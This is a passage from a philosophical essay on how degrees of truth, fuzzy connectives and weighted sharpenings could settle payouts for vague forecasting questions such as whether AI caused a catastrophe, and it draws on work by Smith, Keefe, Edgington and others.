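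A second function converts severity into a degree of truth, with end points chosen to fit the word "catastrophe". Suppose a question writer decides that the claim is false at a severity of 62 or less and fully true at 89 or more, where 89 is the score for a disaster as costly as COVID-19. If the degree of truth rises linearly between those scores, the $2.26 trillion blackouts, which have a severity of 84, get (84 − 62) / (89 − 62), or about 0.8. The $1.4 billion loss gets 0. A worldwide pandemic costing $120 trillion has a severity of 96, but its degree of truth is 1, the same as for COVID-19.

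Somebody has to defend these end points as a reasonable account of how people use the word, or at least of how the question will use it, because the formula alone doesn't determine them.

### Artificial precision

It is hard to defend a particular degree. If the function gives some disaster 0.62, nothing about the disaster or about how people use "catastrophe" seems to make 0.62 right and 0.63 wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of artificial precision. Marra (2013), in *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness*, traces the name to Susan Haack, who complained in 1979 that fuzzy logic makes its users say that a man is tall to degree 0.6 rather than 0.5. Keefe asked what could settle that a coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. Even Smith agrees that nothing could determine that "Bob is bald" is true to degree 0.61 rather than 0.62.

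Marra argues that the objection conflates a problem about logic with a problem about meaning. Logicians can work out which conclusions follow from which premises without giving any actual claim a number. The logician Petr Hájek, whom Marra quotes, said that his subject did not concern "techniques of ascribing concrete truth degrees to concrete propositions". The difficulty begins when someone also assumes that a claim has one exact degree. Marra points out that this is about as strong as an assumption can be without being inconsistent, because it rules out every other degree. A resolver who has to announce a payout must make this assumption, although a logician can avoid it.

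Some statisticians have similarly demanded that anyone who uses fuzzy degrees say what they mean in practice. Lawry (2014), in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, gives the example of a witness who tells a police officer that "the suspect is short" is true to degree 0.6, which leaves it unclear what the officer can infer. For probabilities, the standard answer comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A person with a credence of 0.6 in a claim is willing to pay up to 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if the claim is true. This test doesn't work for a degree of truth until someone has decided what the bet returns in a borderline case.

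With a shared membership function, the officer could work out which height corresponds to 0.6. Similarly, anyone who knows the first function above can work out that a degree of 0.5 means ten thousand deaths. The number has a clear meaning only because two people have agreed on a rule.

Lawry tries to improve on bare agreement. In one model of the word "short", there are two thresholds of height. A suspect below the lower threshold is definitely short, and a suspect above the upper one is definitely not. A suspect between them is a borderline case, and a witness who said "short" in court would not be committing perjury. People are unsure where the thresholds lie, so they can have one degree of belief that the claim is definitely true and another, at least as high, that it is not definitely false. Lawry takes the midpoint of the two as the degree of truth. A judge who thought it 0.3 likely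 that B was definitely a catastrophe, and 0.7 likely that B was at least a borderline one, would arrive at 0.5. Lawry also shows how to connect such numbers with betting. But they depend on the judge's uncertainty about language, so a judge with different beliefs could arrive at a different number.

### Only the ordering matters

One reply to the precision objection is to give up the numbers and keep the comparisons. "C was a catastrophe" is clearly truer than "B was a catastrophe", and we can see this without assigning a number to either. Marrano, building on work by Brian Weatherson and others, treats "more or less true than" as the basic idea and the numbers as a convenient way of representing it. The comparisons need not cover every pair of claims, so there may be no answer to whether "B was a catastrophe" is truer than "the engineers lost control of the agent".

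This puts truth on an ordinal scale, on which only the order of the numbers matters. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, the sizes of the gaps matter too. If truth is only ordinal, the degrees 0, 0.5 and 1 for A, B and C are no better than their squares (0, 0.25 and 1) or their square roots (0, 0.71 and 1).

However, forecasters need to take averages. Marta is certain of B, so she expects a degree of truth of 0.5, 0.25 or 0.71, depending on the set of numbers. Owen thinks A and C are equally likely, so he expects an average of 0.5 with all three sets. For a contract that pays out the degree of truth, Marta should therefore pay the same as Owen, half as much, or more, and the ordering alone doesn't determine which.

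Comparisons can narrow down the numbers further if they include more complicated claims. Suppose "B was a catastrophe" is exactly as true as "B was not a catastrophe". On the usual rule, the negation of a claim with degree *x* has degree 1 − *x*, so both claims must have degree 0.5. In Marrano's framework, a complete ordering of all such claims would fix a unique set of numbers. An incomplete ordering fits many sets, which Marrano considers acceptable because it avoids false precision. Nobody has anything like a complete ordering for harm words, so a forecaster would have to accept that many sets of numbers fit.

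### The number as a modelling choice

Other defenders of degrees, including Roy Cook and Stewart Shapiro, use exact numbers but deny that every decimal place represents something real. A precise model can represent something imprecise well, and the gradual fall from 1 to 0 may represent a real feature of "catastrophe" even if the exact value at ten thousand deaths does not.

Marrano objects that the numbers are too important to such theories to be dismissed as side effects of the model, and that Cook and Shapiro have no general way to tell which features are real. This looks like a serious problem for a philosopher trying to explain what vagueness is. It seems even worse at first for a prediction market, because the payout depends only on the number.

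A contract can solve the problem by setting payouts in advance, which a theory of language can't do. If a rule published before trading sets the payout for ten thousand deaths at 0.50, the resolver doesn't have to discover that B was exactly half a catastrophe. Speed limits work in much the same way. Nothing about safety makes 70 miles an hour right and 71 wrong, but drivers know the limit in advance. The drawback is that the payout measures how true the claim is under one reasonable rule rather than in ordinary English, though traders who dislike the rule can stay away.

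### Many admissible assignments at once

Smith's more ambitious reply, fuzzy plurivaluationism, accepts degrees of truth but denies that our use of language determines a single correct assignment of them. Instead there are many admissible assignments, each perfectly precise, which Williams describes as a "cloud" of acceptable interpretations. A supervaluationist also considers many interpretations, but each of those draws a sharp boundary around "catastrophe", whereas in each of Smith's the degree of truth changes gradually.

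Four logarithmic functions with different end points show what this could mean for B:

| Claim is false at or below | Claim is fully true at or above | Degree of truth for B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | 1 million deaths | 0.50 |
| 100 deaths | 10 million deaths | 0.40 |
| 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 0.33 |
| 1,000 deaths | 10 million deaths | 0.25 |

If all four and no others are admissible, we can say only that B's degree is somewhere from 0.25 to 0.50, and no single value in that range is the correct one. The theory also explains why some unlike claims seem impossible to rank, since different admissible assignments can order them differently.

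One objection is that the limits of what counts as an admissible assignment seem about as unclear as the limits of "catastrophe", even though end points of one death and two deaths are clearly inadmissible. Smith replies that "acceptable interpretation" is not vague in the sense of varying gradually, although it may itself have several acceptable interpretations. Williams is not persuaded that this is enough, because linguists state their theories of meaning in ordinary, vague words. Even so, fuzzy plurivaluationism seems the best of the three replies as an account of language. It allows for there being no fact that determines the second decimal place of a degree, and it still explains why 0.25 is a more reasonable degree for B than 0.99.

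### When money depends on the number

Suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts, each paying $1 times the degree of truth of "AI caused a catastrophe". If B happens, the trader receives $5,000 under the first function in the table and $2,500 under the last.

Fuzzy plurivaluationism doesn't determine which sum is right, because both functions are admissible. While the market is open, a trader can work with a range by offering to buy at one price and sell at a higher one. Lawry mentions a theory of betting by Peter Walley that allows this. But the final payment has to be a single amount. The resolver could average the four degrees and pay 0.37, but that would give the four functions equal weight, which is no better justified than choosing one of them. The ordering reply doesn't settle the amount either, since it supports only the requirement that the payment for a worse disaster should never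 be lower than for a lesser one.

Of the three replies, only the one that treats the number as a modelling choice holds up, provided that the question writer makes that choice in advance. The other two still help to limit the choice. A function that assigned a lower value to fifty million deaths than to ten thousand would get the order wrong, and one that assigned 0.99 to B would probably lie outside the admissible range.

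Once the function is public, a dispute over whether the degree is 0.62 or 0.63 affects only $100 of the trader's possible $10,000. Keefe called exact degrees "just as unacceptable" as a plain true or false. That may be right about language, but exact degrees are more acceptable for payments, because an equally arbitrary line in a yes-or-no contract could decide the whole $10,000.

The choice between the first and last functions, however, changes the payout by a quarter of the maximum. If the writer waits until after the disaster to choose, everyone who holds a contract will already know which function they prefer.

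## Combining graded claims

Nobody disputed AI's part in outcomes B and C, so only the word "catastrophe" was in doubt. Real questions usually have more than one doubtful term. "AI caused a catastrophe" combines two claims, that a catastrophe occurred and that AI caused it, and both can be borderline.

Suppose an attack on a country's hospitals kills six thousand people. Human attackers picked the targets and broke into the first network, and AI agents did the rest. Under the question's published rules, it is true to degree 0.6 that a catastrophe occurred and to degree 0.5 that AI caused the disaster. The resolver has to combine these two numbers into one.

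### Three sets of rules for "and", "or" and "if"

The best-known fuzzy logics are truth-functional, which means that the degree of a compound claim depends only on the degrees of its parts. Three systems are common. If claim A has degree *x* and claim B has degree *y*, their rules are:

| Compound | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not A | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| A and B | the lower of *x* and *y* | *xy* | *x* + *y* − 1, or 0 if that is negative |
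| A or B | the higher of *x* and *y* | *x* + *y* − *xy* | *x* + *y*, or 1 if that is more than 1 |
| If A then B, when *x* is higher than *y* | *y* | *y*/*x* | 1 − *x* + *y* |

When B is at least as true as A, "if A then B" is fully true in all three systems. Some versions of the first two systems have a stricter "not", which makes the negation of any partly true claim wholly false. People also combine connectives from different systems. In *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach present the minimum system's "and" and "or" with Łukasiewicz's "if" as the standard combination.

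For the hospital attack, the rules give:

| Claim | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe occurred and AI caused the disaster | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A catastrophe occurred or AI caused the disaster | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| If a catastrophe occurred, AI caused the disaster | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.9 |

A trader with 10,000 one-dollar contracts on the "and" claim would receive $5,000, $3,000 or $1,000.

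The minimum rule makes an "and" claim as true as its weakest part, so an extra condition lowers the claim's degree of truth only if it is less true than all the others. Łukasiewicz's rule adds up how far each part falls short of full truth. One claim here is 0.4 short and the other is 0.5 short, so together they are 0.9 short. The rules diverge further when a question has more conditions. If five conditions are each true to degree 0.8, the whole is true to degree 0.8 by the minimum rule, 0.33 by the product rule and 0 by Łukasiewicz's.

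The last figure seems too low. Serchuk and colleagues report an example from the philosopher John MacFarlane, in which Jim is tall and bald, each to degree 0.5. Łukasiewicz's rule makes "Jim is tall and bald" wholly false, although it seems reasonable to endorse the combination about as much as each part. Fermüller, reviewing Smith's book, notes that researchers in mathematical fuzzy logic treat the different rules as equally good candidates for different uses of "and". A question writer therefore has to specify which rule the resolver should use, not just "fuzzy logic".

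### How small losses answer the sorites

The usual degree-theoretic answer to the sorites paradox relies on the rule for "if". Under a linear membership function, which is simpler than the logarithmic ones, a disaster with *n* deaths is a catastrophe to degree *n*/10,000, for *n* up to 10,000. The hospital attack's 0.6 comes from this function.

The troublesome premise was that if *n* deaths make a catastrophe, so do *n* − 1. Under Łukasiewicz's rule, each instance has the degree

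1 − *n*/10,000 + (*n* − 1)/10,000 = 0.9999.

When someone reasons from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", this system guarantees only that B's degree is at least the sum of the other two degrees minus 1. The claim about ten thousand deaths is fully true, and each step down from it lowers the guaranteed degree by 0.0001. The guarantee is 0.9999 after one step, 0.9998 after two, 0.6 after four thousand, and 0 after ten thousand.

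This explains both why the argument fails and why it is tempting. No single death decides whether a disaster is a catastrophe, and each step of the argument is true to degree 0.9999, which is so close to 1 that people accept it as simply true. In a short argument, the resulting error is small. If last year's disaster counted and this year's was one death short of it, a resolver who counts this year's too makes little error, unless a long line of earlier resolvers reasoned the same way.

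The answer depends on Łukasiewicz's "if". Under the minimum system's "if", the step from 5,000 deaths to 4,999 is true only to degree 0.4999. Under the product rule, that step is nearly true, but the step from two deaths to one is only half true. In both systems, the step from one death to none is wholly false.

The premise's degree of truth also depends on its wording. In classical logic, "if *n* deaths make a catastrophe, so do *n* − 1" is equivalent to "it is not the case that *n* deaths make a catastrophe and *n* − 1 do not". With the minimum rule for "and", the second version falls to degree 0.5 around the middle of the series. The philosopher Brian Weatherson argued that this is a serious problem for fuzzy logic, because the second version is more compelling than the first.

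Serchuk and colleagues tested a form of that claim on 243 students at the University of Calgary, who ranked four statements by how persuasively they expressed the vagueness of "heap" or "rich". Contrary to Weatherson, 63 per cent ranked the "if" version above the "not both" version. But 67 per cent ranked "not both" above a third version, "either *n* is not a heap or *n* − 1 is", and the minimum system always gives those two the same degree. The students may have reacted to clumsy wording, since the "not both" version began "The following statement is false". The result is still a difficulty for the claim that fuzzy logic simply follows common sense. Łukasiewicz's own "and" would raise the "not both" version's degree of truth to 0.9999, but it brings back the problem about Jim.

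### Contradictions and linked claims

A more basic objection applies to all three systems. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, imagines a blob that is on the border between pink and red and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is neither clearly true nor clearly false. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other. Both sentences join two borderline claims with "and", so the status of the whole must depend on how the parts are related as well as on how true each part is. Fine calls such relations penumbral connections, after the "penumbra" of borderline cases around a vague word.

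The objection doesn't need two colour words. Fine thinks a claim of the form "P and not P" is surely false even when P is borderline. Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, notes that critics, including Timothy Williamson in a 1994 book on vagueness, often hold it against fuzzy theories that they make some contradictions half true. If "it was a catastrophe" has degree 0.5, so does "it was not a catastrophe", and the rules for "and" give:

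| Claim | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Degree it should intuitively have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was a catastrophe and it was a catastrophe | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| It was a catastrophe and it was not a catastrophe | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The minimum rule gets the first row right, and Łukasiewicz's rule gets the second. No truth-functional rule can get both right, because the inputs are 0.5 and 0.5 in both rows, so the output must be the same.

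Comparisons between events cause similar trouble. Suppose two disasters differ only in their death tolls, which are 4,900 and 5,100. It can't be that the less deadly disaster was a catastrophe and the deadlier one was not. But the even membership function gives both halves of that claim a degree of 0.49, so the minimum rule gives the whole claim 0.49. Łukasiewicz's rule correctly gives it 0, but also gives 0 to the claim that both disasters were catastrophes, which should be as true as the claim that the less deadly one was.

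### Smith's defence of the minimum rule

Smith accepts that some contradictions are half true but argues that we can still keep classical logic. On Smith's definition, as Williams explains it, an argument is valid if its conclusion is at least half true whenever its premises are more than half true. Under the minimum system's rules, "It was a catastrophe or it was not" always has a degree of truth of at least 0.5, so it counts as a logical truth. "It was and was not a catastrophe" never exceeds 0.5, so it is never true enough to serve as a premise. With the minimum system's "and", "or" and "not", the valid arguments are exactly those of classical logic.

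However, Fermüller points out that Smith's definition no longer matches classical logic once the language includes Łukasiewicz's "if". Suppose A has degree 0.6 and B has degree 0.4, so that "if A then B" has degree 0.8. The premises A and "if A then B" are both more than half true, but the conclusion B is less than half true, so modus ponens is invalid. A degree theorist who wants Smith's defence of classical logic therefore can't also explain the sorites by saying that every "if" statement in it is 0.9999 true. Smith instead explains it by saying that people usually treat claims about very similar cases as equally true, which is harmless until the differences accumulate.

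Williams objects that logic is supposed to guide belief, yet Smith's theory of belief leaves a person only half confident of some claims that this logic counts as logical truths. Williams also finds it implausible that an outright contradiction could deserve middling confidence. So Smith seems to have shown that the minimum rule changes little about which arguments are valid, but not that it gives contradictions the right degrees.

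### Verities and weighted sharpenings

Other theorists keep the degrees and give up truth-functionality. Edgington's verities, introduced earlier as degrees of closeness to clear truth, combine as probabilities do. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains that the key notion is conditional verity, which is the value B would have if one decided to count A as definitely true. The rule for "and" is

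verity of (A and B) = verity of A × conditional verity of B given A.

Anyone who counts a disaster with 4,900 deaths as a catastrophe must also count one with 5,100. Given that the less deadly disaster was a catastrophe, "the deadlier one was a catastrophe" therefore has a conditional verity of 1, and "the deadlier one was not" has a conditional verity of 0. So "both were catastrophes" has a verity of 0.49 × 1 = 0.49, and "only the less deadly one was" has a verity of 0.49 × 0 = 0. Contradictions always have a verity of 0 because the second claim has a conditional verity of 0 given the first.

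For the hospital attack, the two separate degrees no longer determine the degree of the combined claim. If counting the attack as a catastrophe has no bearing on whether AI caused it, the conditional verity is 0.5 and the combined claim gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, as under the product rule. The result could be as high as 0.5 if the claims overlap as much as possible, as under the minimum rule, or as low as 0.1 if they overlap as little as possible, as under the Łukasiewicz rule. Results outside this range would violate the laws of probability.

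A conditional verity is harder to interpret when neither claim settles the other, and Keefe has doubts about the notion outside straightforward cases. Suppose we decide to count 4,900 deaths as a catastrophe and want to know to what degree 4,800 deaths is then one. Edgington answers that the decision rescales the remaining borderline cases, so that those just below 4,900 come close to clear truth. Edgington doesn't say what verities derive from or why they should behave like probabilities. Decock and Douven try to explain both with a spatial model of concepts, in which verities come from how concepts relate to one another.

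Weighted sharpenings give the same mathematics a more concrete basis. Each sharpening gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and a claim's degree is the total weight of the sharpenings on which it is true. Fine's own theory is supervaluationist and makes every contradiction false, because no sharpening could make one true. It has no degrees, but David Lewis and Hans Kamp showed in the 1970s how to add them. Williams recommends this approach to people who dislike the degrees Smith gives to compound claims.

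For "catastrophe", we could use ten thousand equally weighted sharpenings, which set the minimum at one death, two deaths and so on up to ten thousand. The hospital attack is a catastrophe on six thousand of them, so the claim that it was a catastrophe is again true to degree 0.6. "It was and was not a catastrophe" is true on none of them, and "it was or was not a catastrophe" is true on all of them.

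The analysis of the sorites is almost the same as before. "It is not the case that *n* deaths make a catastrophe and *n* − 1 do not" is false only on the sharpening that puts the line at exactly *n*, so each instance has degree 0.9999. The philosopher Ernest Adams proved that in a valid argument, the amount by which the conclusion's probability falls short of 1 can't exceed the sum of the premises' shortfalls, and Edgington showed that the same holds for verities. Ten thousand shortfalls of 0.0001 add up to 1, which is just enough to allow a wholly false conclusion. Keefe compares this with an author who believes every sentence in a long book but also reasonably believes that the book contains a mistake.

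The comparison fails when the sorites has a single general premise, that no one death ever makes the difference. Every sharpening sets an exact threshold, so this premise has degree 0. Its negation, that some exact number of deaths marks the start of catastrophe, has degree 1, although the claim that any particular number does so has degree at most 0.0001. Under Łukasiewicz's rule for "if", by contrast, the general premise has the same degree as its least true instance, 0.9999.

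Edgington treats the long version, with its thousands of separate premises, as the basic one. Keefe replies that people accept the general premise for the same reason they accept each instance, which is that one death seems too small a difference to matter. They don't infer it from the instances, since hardly anyone has an opinion about 5,237 deaths in particular. Keefe's reply seems right, and it means that verities and weighted sharpenings explain the appeal of the sorites less well than Łukasiewicz's rule does. But they better preserve the links between claims, which matters more to someone who has to settle a compound question.

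### Whether people accept borderline contradictions

Critics of the minimum rule usually take it as obvious that "it was and was not a catastrophe" is wholly false. Several experiments suggest that many people would disagree, although the experiments don't clearly support the minimum rule either.

Ripley showed 149 students at the University of North Carolina seven pictures of a circle and a square at varying distances from each other. Each student saw one contradictory sentence, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", and rated their agreement with it for every picture on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over half (76) gave ratings that rose to a peak between the clear cases and then fell. Only 14 gave every picture the lowest rating, as someone who thinks contradictions are always wholly false should.

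Students disagreed about which picture was the best borderline case, so averaging the ratings for each picture hid how strongly many of them agreed with the contradictions. The highest average for any picture was 4.1, close to the midpoint of 4, which seems to support a theory that makes contradictions at most half true. But the average of each student's own highest rating was 5.3, and far more students peaked at 7 than at any other number. A fuzzy theorist could say that students who answered 7 were sometimes asserting the contradiction only half-heartedly, but Ripley points out that the theorist would then need to explain what sort of scale would reveal the difference. Ripley's preferred theory treats borderline contradictions as true, which raises the opposite puzzle of why agreement was not higher.

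The students may have used a looser standard of "near" in the first half of the sentence and a stricter one in the second, in which case they weren't agreeing with a contradiction. But half of Ripley's sentence types use "near" only once, as in "The circle both is and isn't near the square", and students agreed with these about as much as with the longer ones. This makes a simple version of the explanation unlikely. Ripley thinks a subtler version remains plausible, in which people judge each half separately and their standard shifts between the two judgements.

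In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University a police line-up of five men of different heights. For the man who was 5 feet 11 inches, 44.7 per cent said it was true that he was "tall and not tall", 40.8 per cent said it was false, and the rest couldn't tell. More of the students, 53.9 per cent, agreed that he was "neither tall nor not tall".

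Agreement of 44.7 per cent does not imply a degree of truth of about 0.45. Of the 34 students who called "tall and not tall" true, about a third also called "tall" false and "not tall" false. The minimum rule can't account for this, because it never makes an "and" claim truer than either of its parts. Verities and weighted sharpenings can't either. Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that people normally take "tall" in a demanding sense, but relax that sense when it would make a sentence trivially false. "Tall and not tall" then means "borderline". Égré derives such patterns from a different model, in which people perceive heights with some error and compare them with a subjective standard.

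Serchuk and colleagues got a much more negative response from 350 students in Calgary. The students read that a woman named Susan was somewhere between clearly rich and clearly not rich, or read the same description with "heavy" in place of "rich". For "Susan is rich and Susan is not rich" and the "heavy" version, 56 per cent chose "false" and 19 per cent "true". Only 9 per cent chose "partially true and partially false", the option closest to what the minimum rule predicts. The results may differ from those of the line-up because the students read a description instead of looking at a person.

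Only 32 per cent of the same students agreed with classical logic that "either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich" is true, and 39 per cent said it was false. Keefe had earlier suggested that people hear such a sentence as "either definitely rich or definitely not rich", which is false of Susan. That could explain the result, but Serchuk and colleagues didn't ask about the "definitely" version.

People's reactions to compound sentences are a poor basis for choosing a rule for combining degrees of truth, because they depend on wording and presentation, and people may be judging a different claim from the one the experimenter had in mind. A panel of judges who rated "a catastrophe occurred", "AI caused it" and the combined claim separately could easily give three numbers that no system can reconcile.

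### Answer options that must sum to 1

The choice of rule matters most when a question has several answer options and exactly one should be right. The payouts on the options should then add up to 1. For a single graded claim this is easy, because "yes" pays *x* and "no" pays 1 − *x* in every system. Once the options are compound claims, the total can go wrong. Here is the hospital attack again:

| Answer option | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
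|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe occurred and AI caused it | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A catastrophe occurred but AI did not cause it | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| No catastrophe occurred | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If a platform sells one contract on each option for a total of $1, the platform loses 40 cents per set under the minimum rule, while the buyers lose 40 cents per set under Łukasiewicz's rule.

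The product rule works here but not everywhere. Suppose the options are "catastrophe", "serious disaster but not a catastrophe" and "neither", and that the attack was a serious disaster to degree 0.9 and a catastrophe to degree 0.6. Every catastrophe is also a serious disaster, so the middle option should get the difference, 0.3, for a total of 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. The product rule gives the middle option 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, for a total of 1.06, and the minimum rule gives it 0.4, for a total of 1.1. This time Łukasiewicz's rule gives the right answer, because one claim implies the other.

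Dividing every payout by the total would make the payouts sum to 1, but it would also pay less to people who bet against a catastrophe whenever the writer split "catastrophe" into two options. In the table above, it would cut the minimum rule's payout on "no catastrophe occurred" from 0.4 to 0.29. If the writer had offered only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the same contract would have paid 0.4.

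A better method is to spread a total weight of 1 over the possible combinations of readings, as the theory of weighted sharpenings does. Readers who take "catastrophe" broadly may also tend to take "caused" broadly, so the writer might choose these weights for the hospital attack:

| | AI caused the disaster | AI did not cause the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| It was a catastrophe | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| It was not a catastrophe | 0.1 | 0.3 |

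The rows and columns preserve the original degrees of 0.6 and 0.5. The three answer options now resolve to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 1. Splitting or merging the options would not change this total.

This approach requires the writer to supply more information. Two claims need one number beyond their separate degrees, such as the 0.4 in the top left corner, and the writer can choose any value from 0.1 to 0.5. Three claims can need four extra numbers, and few writers could defend them all. Making all but one of the claims precise is usually easier, for example by listing exactly which kinds of AI involvement count as a cause. If two graded claims have to stay in the question and nothing obvious connects them, the product rule is a reasonable default, provided the writer announces it before anyone forecasts.

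## Keeping degrees of truth apart from degrees of belief

Degrees of truth are numbers from 0 to 1, so they look like probabilities. The main objection to using them in forecasting is that people will confuse how true a claim is with how likely it is. The case of Marta and Owen, who both answered 0.5 to the catastrophe question, is a good test of how much harm this confusion could do.

Owen and Marta can both reach 0.5 by the same calculation. A claim's expected degree of truth is the average of its degrees of truth over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Owen gives A and C a credence of 0.5 each, so his figure is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Marta is certain of B, so hers is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

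### Same number, different forecasts

Suppose a reliable report appears in 2030 that is four times as likely if C is coming as if A is. Owen's odds on C go from 1:1 to 4:1, and his number rises to 0.8. Marta has ruled out both A and C, so her number stays at 0.5.

Now suppose there is no such report, but the forecasting platform publishes a membership function that assigns B a degree of 0.25. Marta's number drops to 0.25, although she has learned nothing about the world. Owen's stays at 0.5, because any sensible function still assigns 0 to A and 1 to C.

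| New information | Owen's number | Marta's number |
|---|---|---|
| A report that favours C over A by four to one | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A published rule that gives B 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

They would also want different protection. Suppose a hospital group would lose nothing in A, $10 million in B and $20 million in C. Its expected loss is $10 million on either forecast. An insurer offers to cover the whole loss for $11 million. If the group's managers agree with Owen, they may well accept, since the extra $1 million protects them from losing $20 million. If they agree with Marta, they should refuse and spend the money on backup generators instead, because they would be paying $11 million to avoid a certain loss of $10 million.

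Either A or C would surprise Owen about as much as the result of a coin toss, while B would not surprise Marta at all. If B happens and the question resolves at 0.5, Owen's number will match the resolution exactly, even though he thought B was impossible.

### Smith's single degree of belief

Smith, whose defence of degrees of truth came up earlier, accepts that Owen and Marta have different views about the future but holds that they believe the catastrophe claim to the same degree. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, sets out this theory before criticising it. Its central idea is that a person's degree of belief in a claim *S* simply is its expected degree of truth:

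credence in *S* = P(*w*<sub>1</sub>) × *S*(*w*<sub>1</sub>) + … + P(*w*<sub>n</sub>) × *S*(*w*<sub>n</sub>).

Here *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>n</sub> are the ways things might be, P is the person's probability for each, and *S*(*w*) is how true *S* would be in that case. The forecaster in the first section, who gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, has a credence of 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2.

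The formula gives an ordinary probability if none of the possible outcomes is borderline, because every *S*(*w*) is then 0 or 1. If the person is certain what will happen, only one term of the sum is left, and the credence equals the degree of truth. Smith considers covering both cases with one formula a merit of the theory, because degrees of belief that come from vagueness do not seem to obey the laws of probability.

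Smith's main argument for a single number starts from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's idea that how strongly someone believes a claim is a matter of how strongly they tend to act as if it were true. Suppose you meet a dog called Fido, and you are unsure both how he behaves and whether such behaviour would count as "dangerous". When Fido barks, you can back away slowly or run away screaming, but you can't do both. Smith concludes that your tendency to act as if Fido is dangerous has only one strength, even if both kinds of uncertainty contribute to it.

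Keefe replies that a single action doesn't require a single strength of tendency behind it. This seems right. Owen would stockpile vaccines and Marta would buy generators. Each action is definite, but it is hard to say who is acting more strongly as if there will be a catastrophe.

### Half-belief in "catastrophe or no catastrophe"

Smith uses the minimum system's rules for "and" and "or", which work on each outcome separately. Averaging the results over the outcomes gives:

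| Claim | Owen's credence | Marta's credence |
|---|---|---|
| It was a catastrophe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It was not a catastrophe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It was a catastrophe or it was not | 1 | 0.5 |
| It was a catastrophe and it was not | 0 | 0.5 |

So Marta, who is sure of everything that will happen, should be only half confident that there either will or will not be a catastrophe. Many people would take this as proof that the reasoning contains a mistake.

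Smith offers two defences. The first is that a claim is good enough to assert if it is at least half true, so Marta can always assert "It was a catastrophe or it was not", which is still a logical truth in Smith's logic. Second, Smith argues that nobody can trick a person with these credences into a set of bets that is sure to lose, provided that each bet pays in proportion to how true the claim turns out to be. If B happens, such a bet on "catastrophe or no catastrophe" pays 0.5, the same amount Marta should have been willing to pay for it.

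The first defence weakens the link between logic and belief, as Williams complained. Williams describes another logic that would restore the link and mentions that it emerged from an exchange with Smith. In this logic, a conclusion follows only if it can never be less true than the premise, so a person's credence in the conclusion should never be lower than their credence in the premise. But "catastrophe or no catastrophe" is not a logical truth here, so Smith would have to give up the claim that people should follow classical logic in what they believe.

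The second defence is sound only if the question writer has chosen the minimum system, under which a reader could tell Owen and Marta apart by asking about "catastrophe or no catastrophe". With weighted sharpenings, a bet on that claim pays 1 whatever happens, so Marta's credence should be 1. This result is more sensible, but Owen and Marta now agree in all four rows of the table, and their expected degrees of truth obey the laws of probability throughout. Asking about "catastrophe or no catastrophe" therefore no longer distinguishes them, and the forecasters have to explain what their numbers mean.

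### Keefe's objections

Keefe's first complaint is that Smith's formula combines the believer's subjective probabilities with objective degrees of truth. Suppose Bob and Cam both know exactly how tall Tek is, and Tek is borderline tall. Bob applies the word "tall" more generously than Cam and would draw the line lower if forced to. It is natural to say that Bob believes "Tek is tall" more strongly than Cam does. Yet Smith's formula gives them both the same credence, which is the sentence's actual degree of truth.

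One could reply that ordinary probability theory also relies on objective truth values. Keefe answers that in probability theory, the believer's own judgement of what is likely determines how much each possibility counts. Once Bob and Cam know all the facts about Tek, they have no uncertainty of that kind, but they still disagree, and the formula cannot represent their disagreement. Two judges who know everything about B and lean towards 0.3 and 0.6 are in the same position. The objection matters less if a question has a published membership function, because a judge who would personally say 0.6 can still work out that the rule gives 0.5.

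Keefe also doubts that people's behaviour tracks degrees of truth. In a case adapted from Edgington, someone who wants coffee has no desire for a drink on the border between coffee and tea, and this doesn't change as the drink gets closer to coffee. Perhaps this person really wants something that is definitely coffee. But people can also have some interest in borderline drinks that are nearly coffee, and this interest can fall quickly towards the middle of the range. This pattern doesn't match the degrees of truth of either "this is coffee" or "this is definitely coffee".

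Smith's example is choosing a tall player for a basketball team, where "the taller the better". Keefe points out that beliefs about height are enough to explain such a choice, because the chooser prefers whichever player is taller and doesn't need to judge who is "tall". Similarly, an agency that wants as few deaths as possible needs forecasts of deaths, and a credence in "catastrophe" adds nothing to them.

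These credences are also hard to measure. Betting odds are the standard measure of an ordinary credence, but Smith thinks it irrational to place an ordinary bet on a claim that may turn out borderline, because nobody could settle the bet. Smith also describes a bet with partial winnings, which Keefe calls "in practice unworkable" for the same reason. Keefe is too pessimistic about forecasting questions, where a rule published in advance can settle the payment. The price of such a bet would measure what people expect the rule to pay, which may differ from what they believe about catastrophe in the ordinary sense of the word.

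Without bets, one could try to measure degrees of truth by asking people to choose between things. Keefe imagines someone who wants a red ball and a big rabbit equally, and has to choose between a borderline red ball and a borderline big rabbit. The choice might well be arbitrary, and would be a weak basis for a precise numerical scale.

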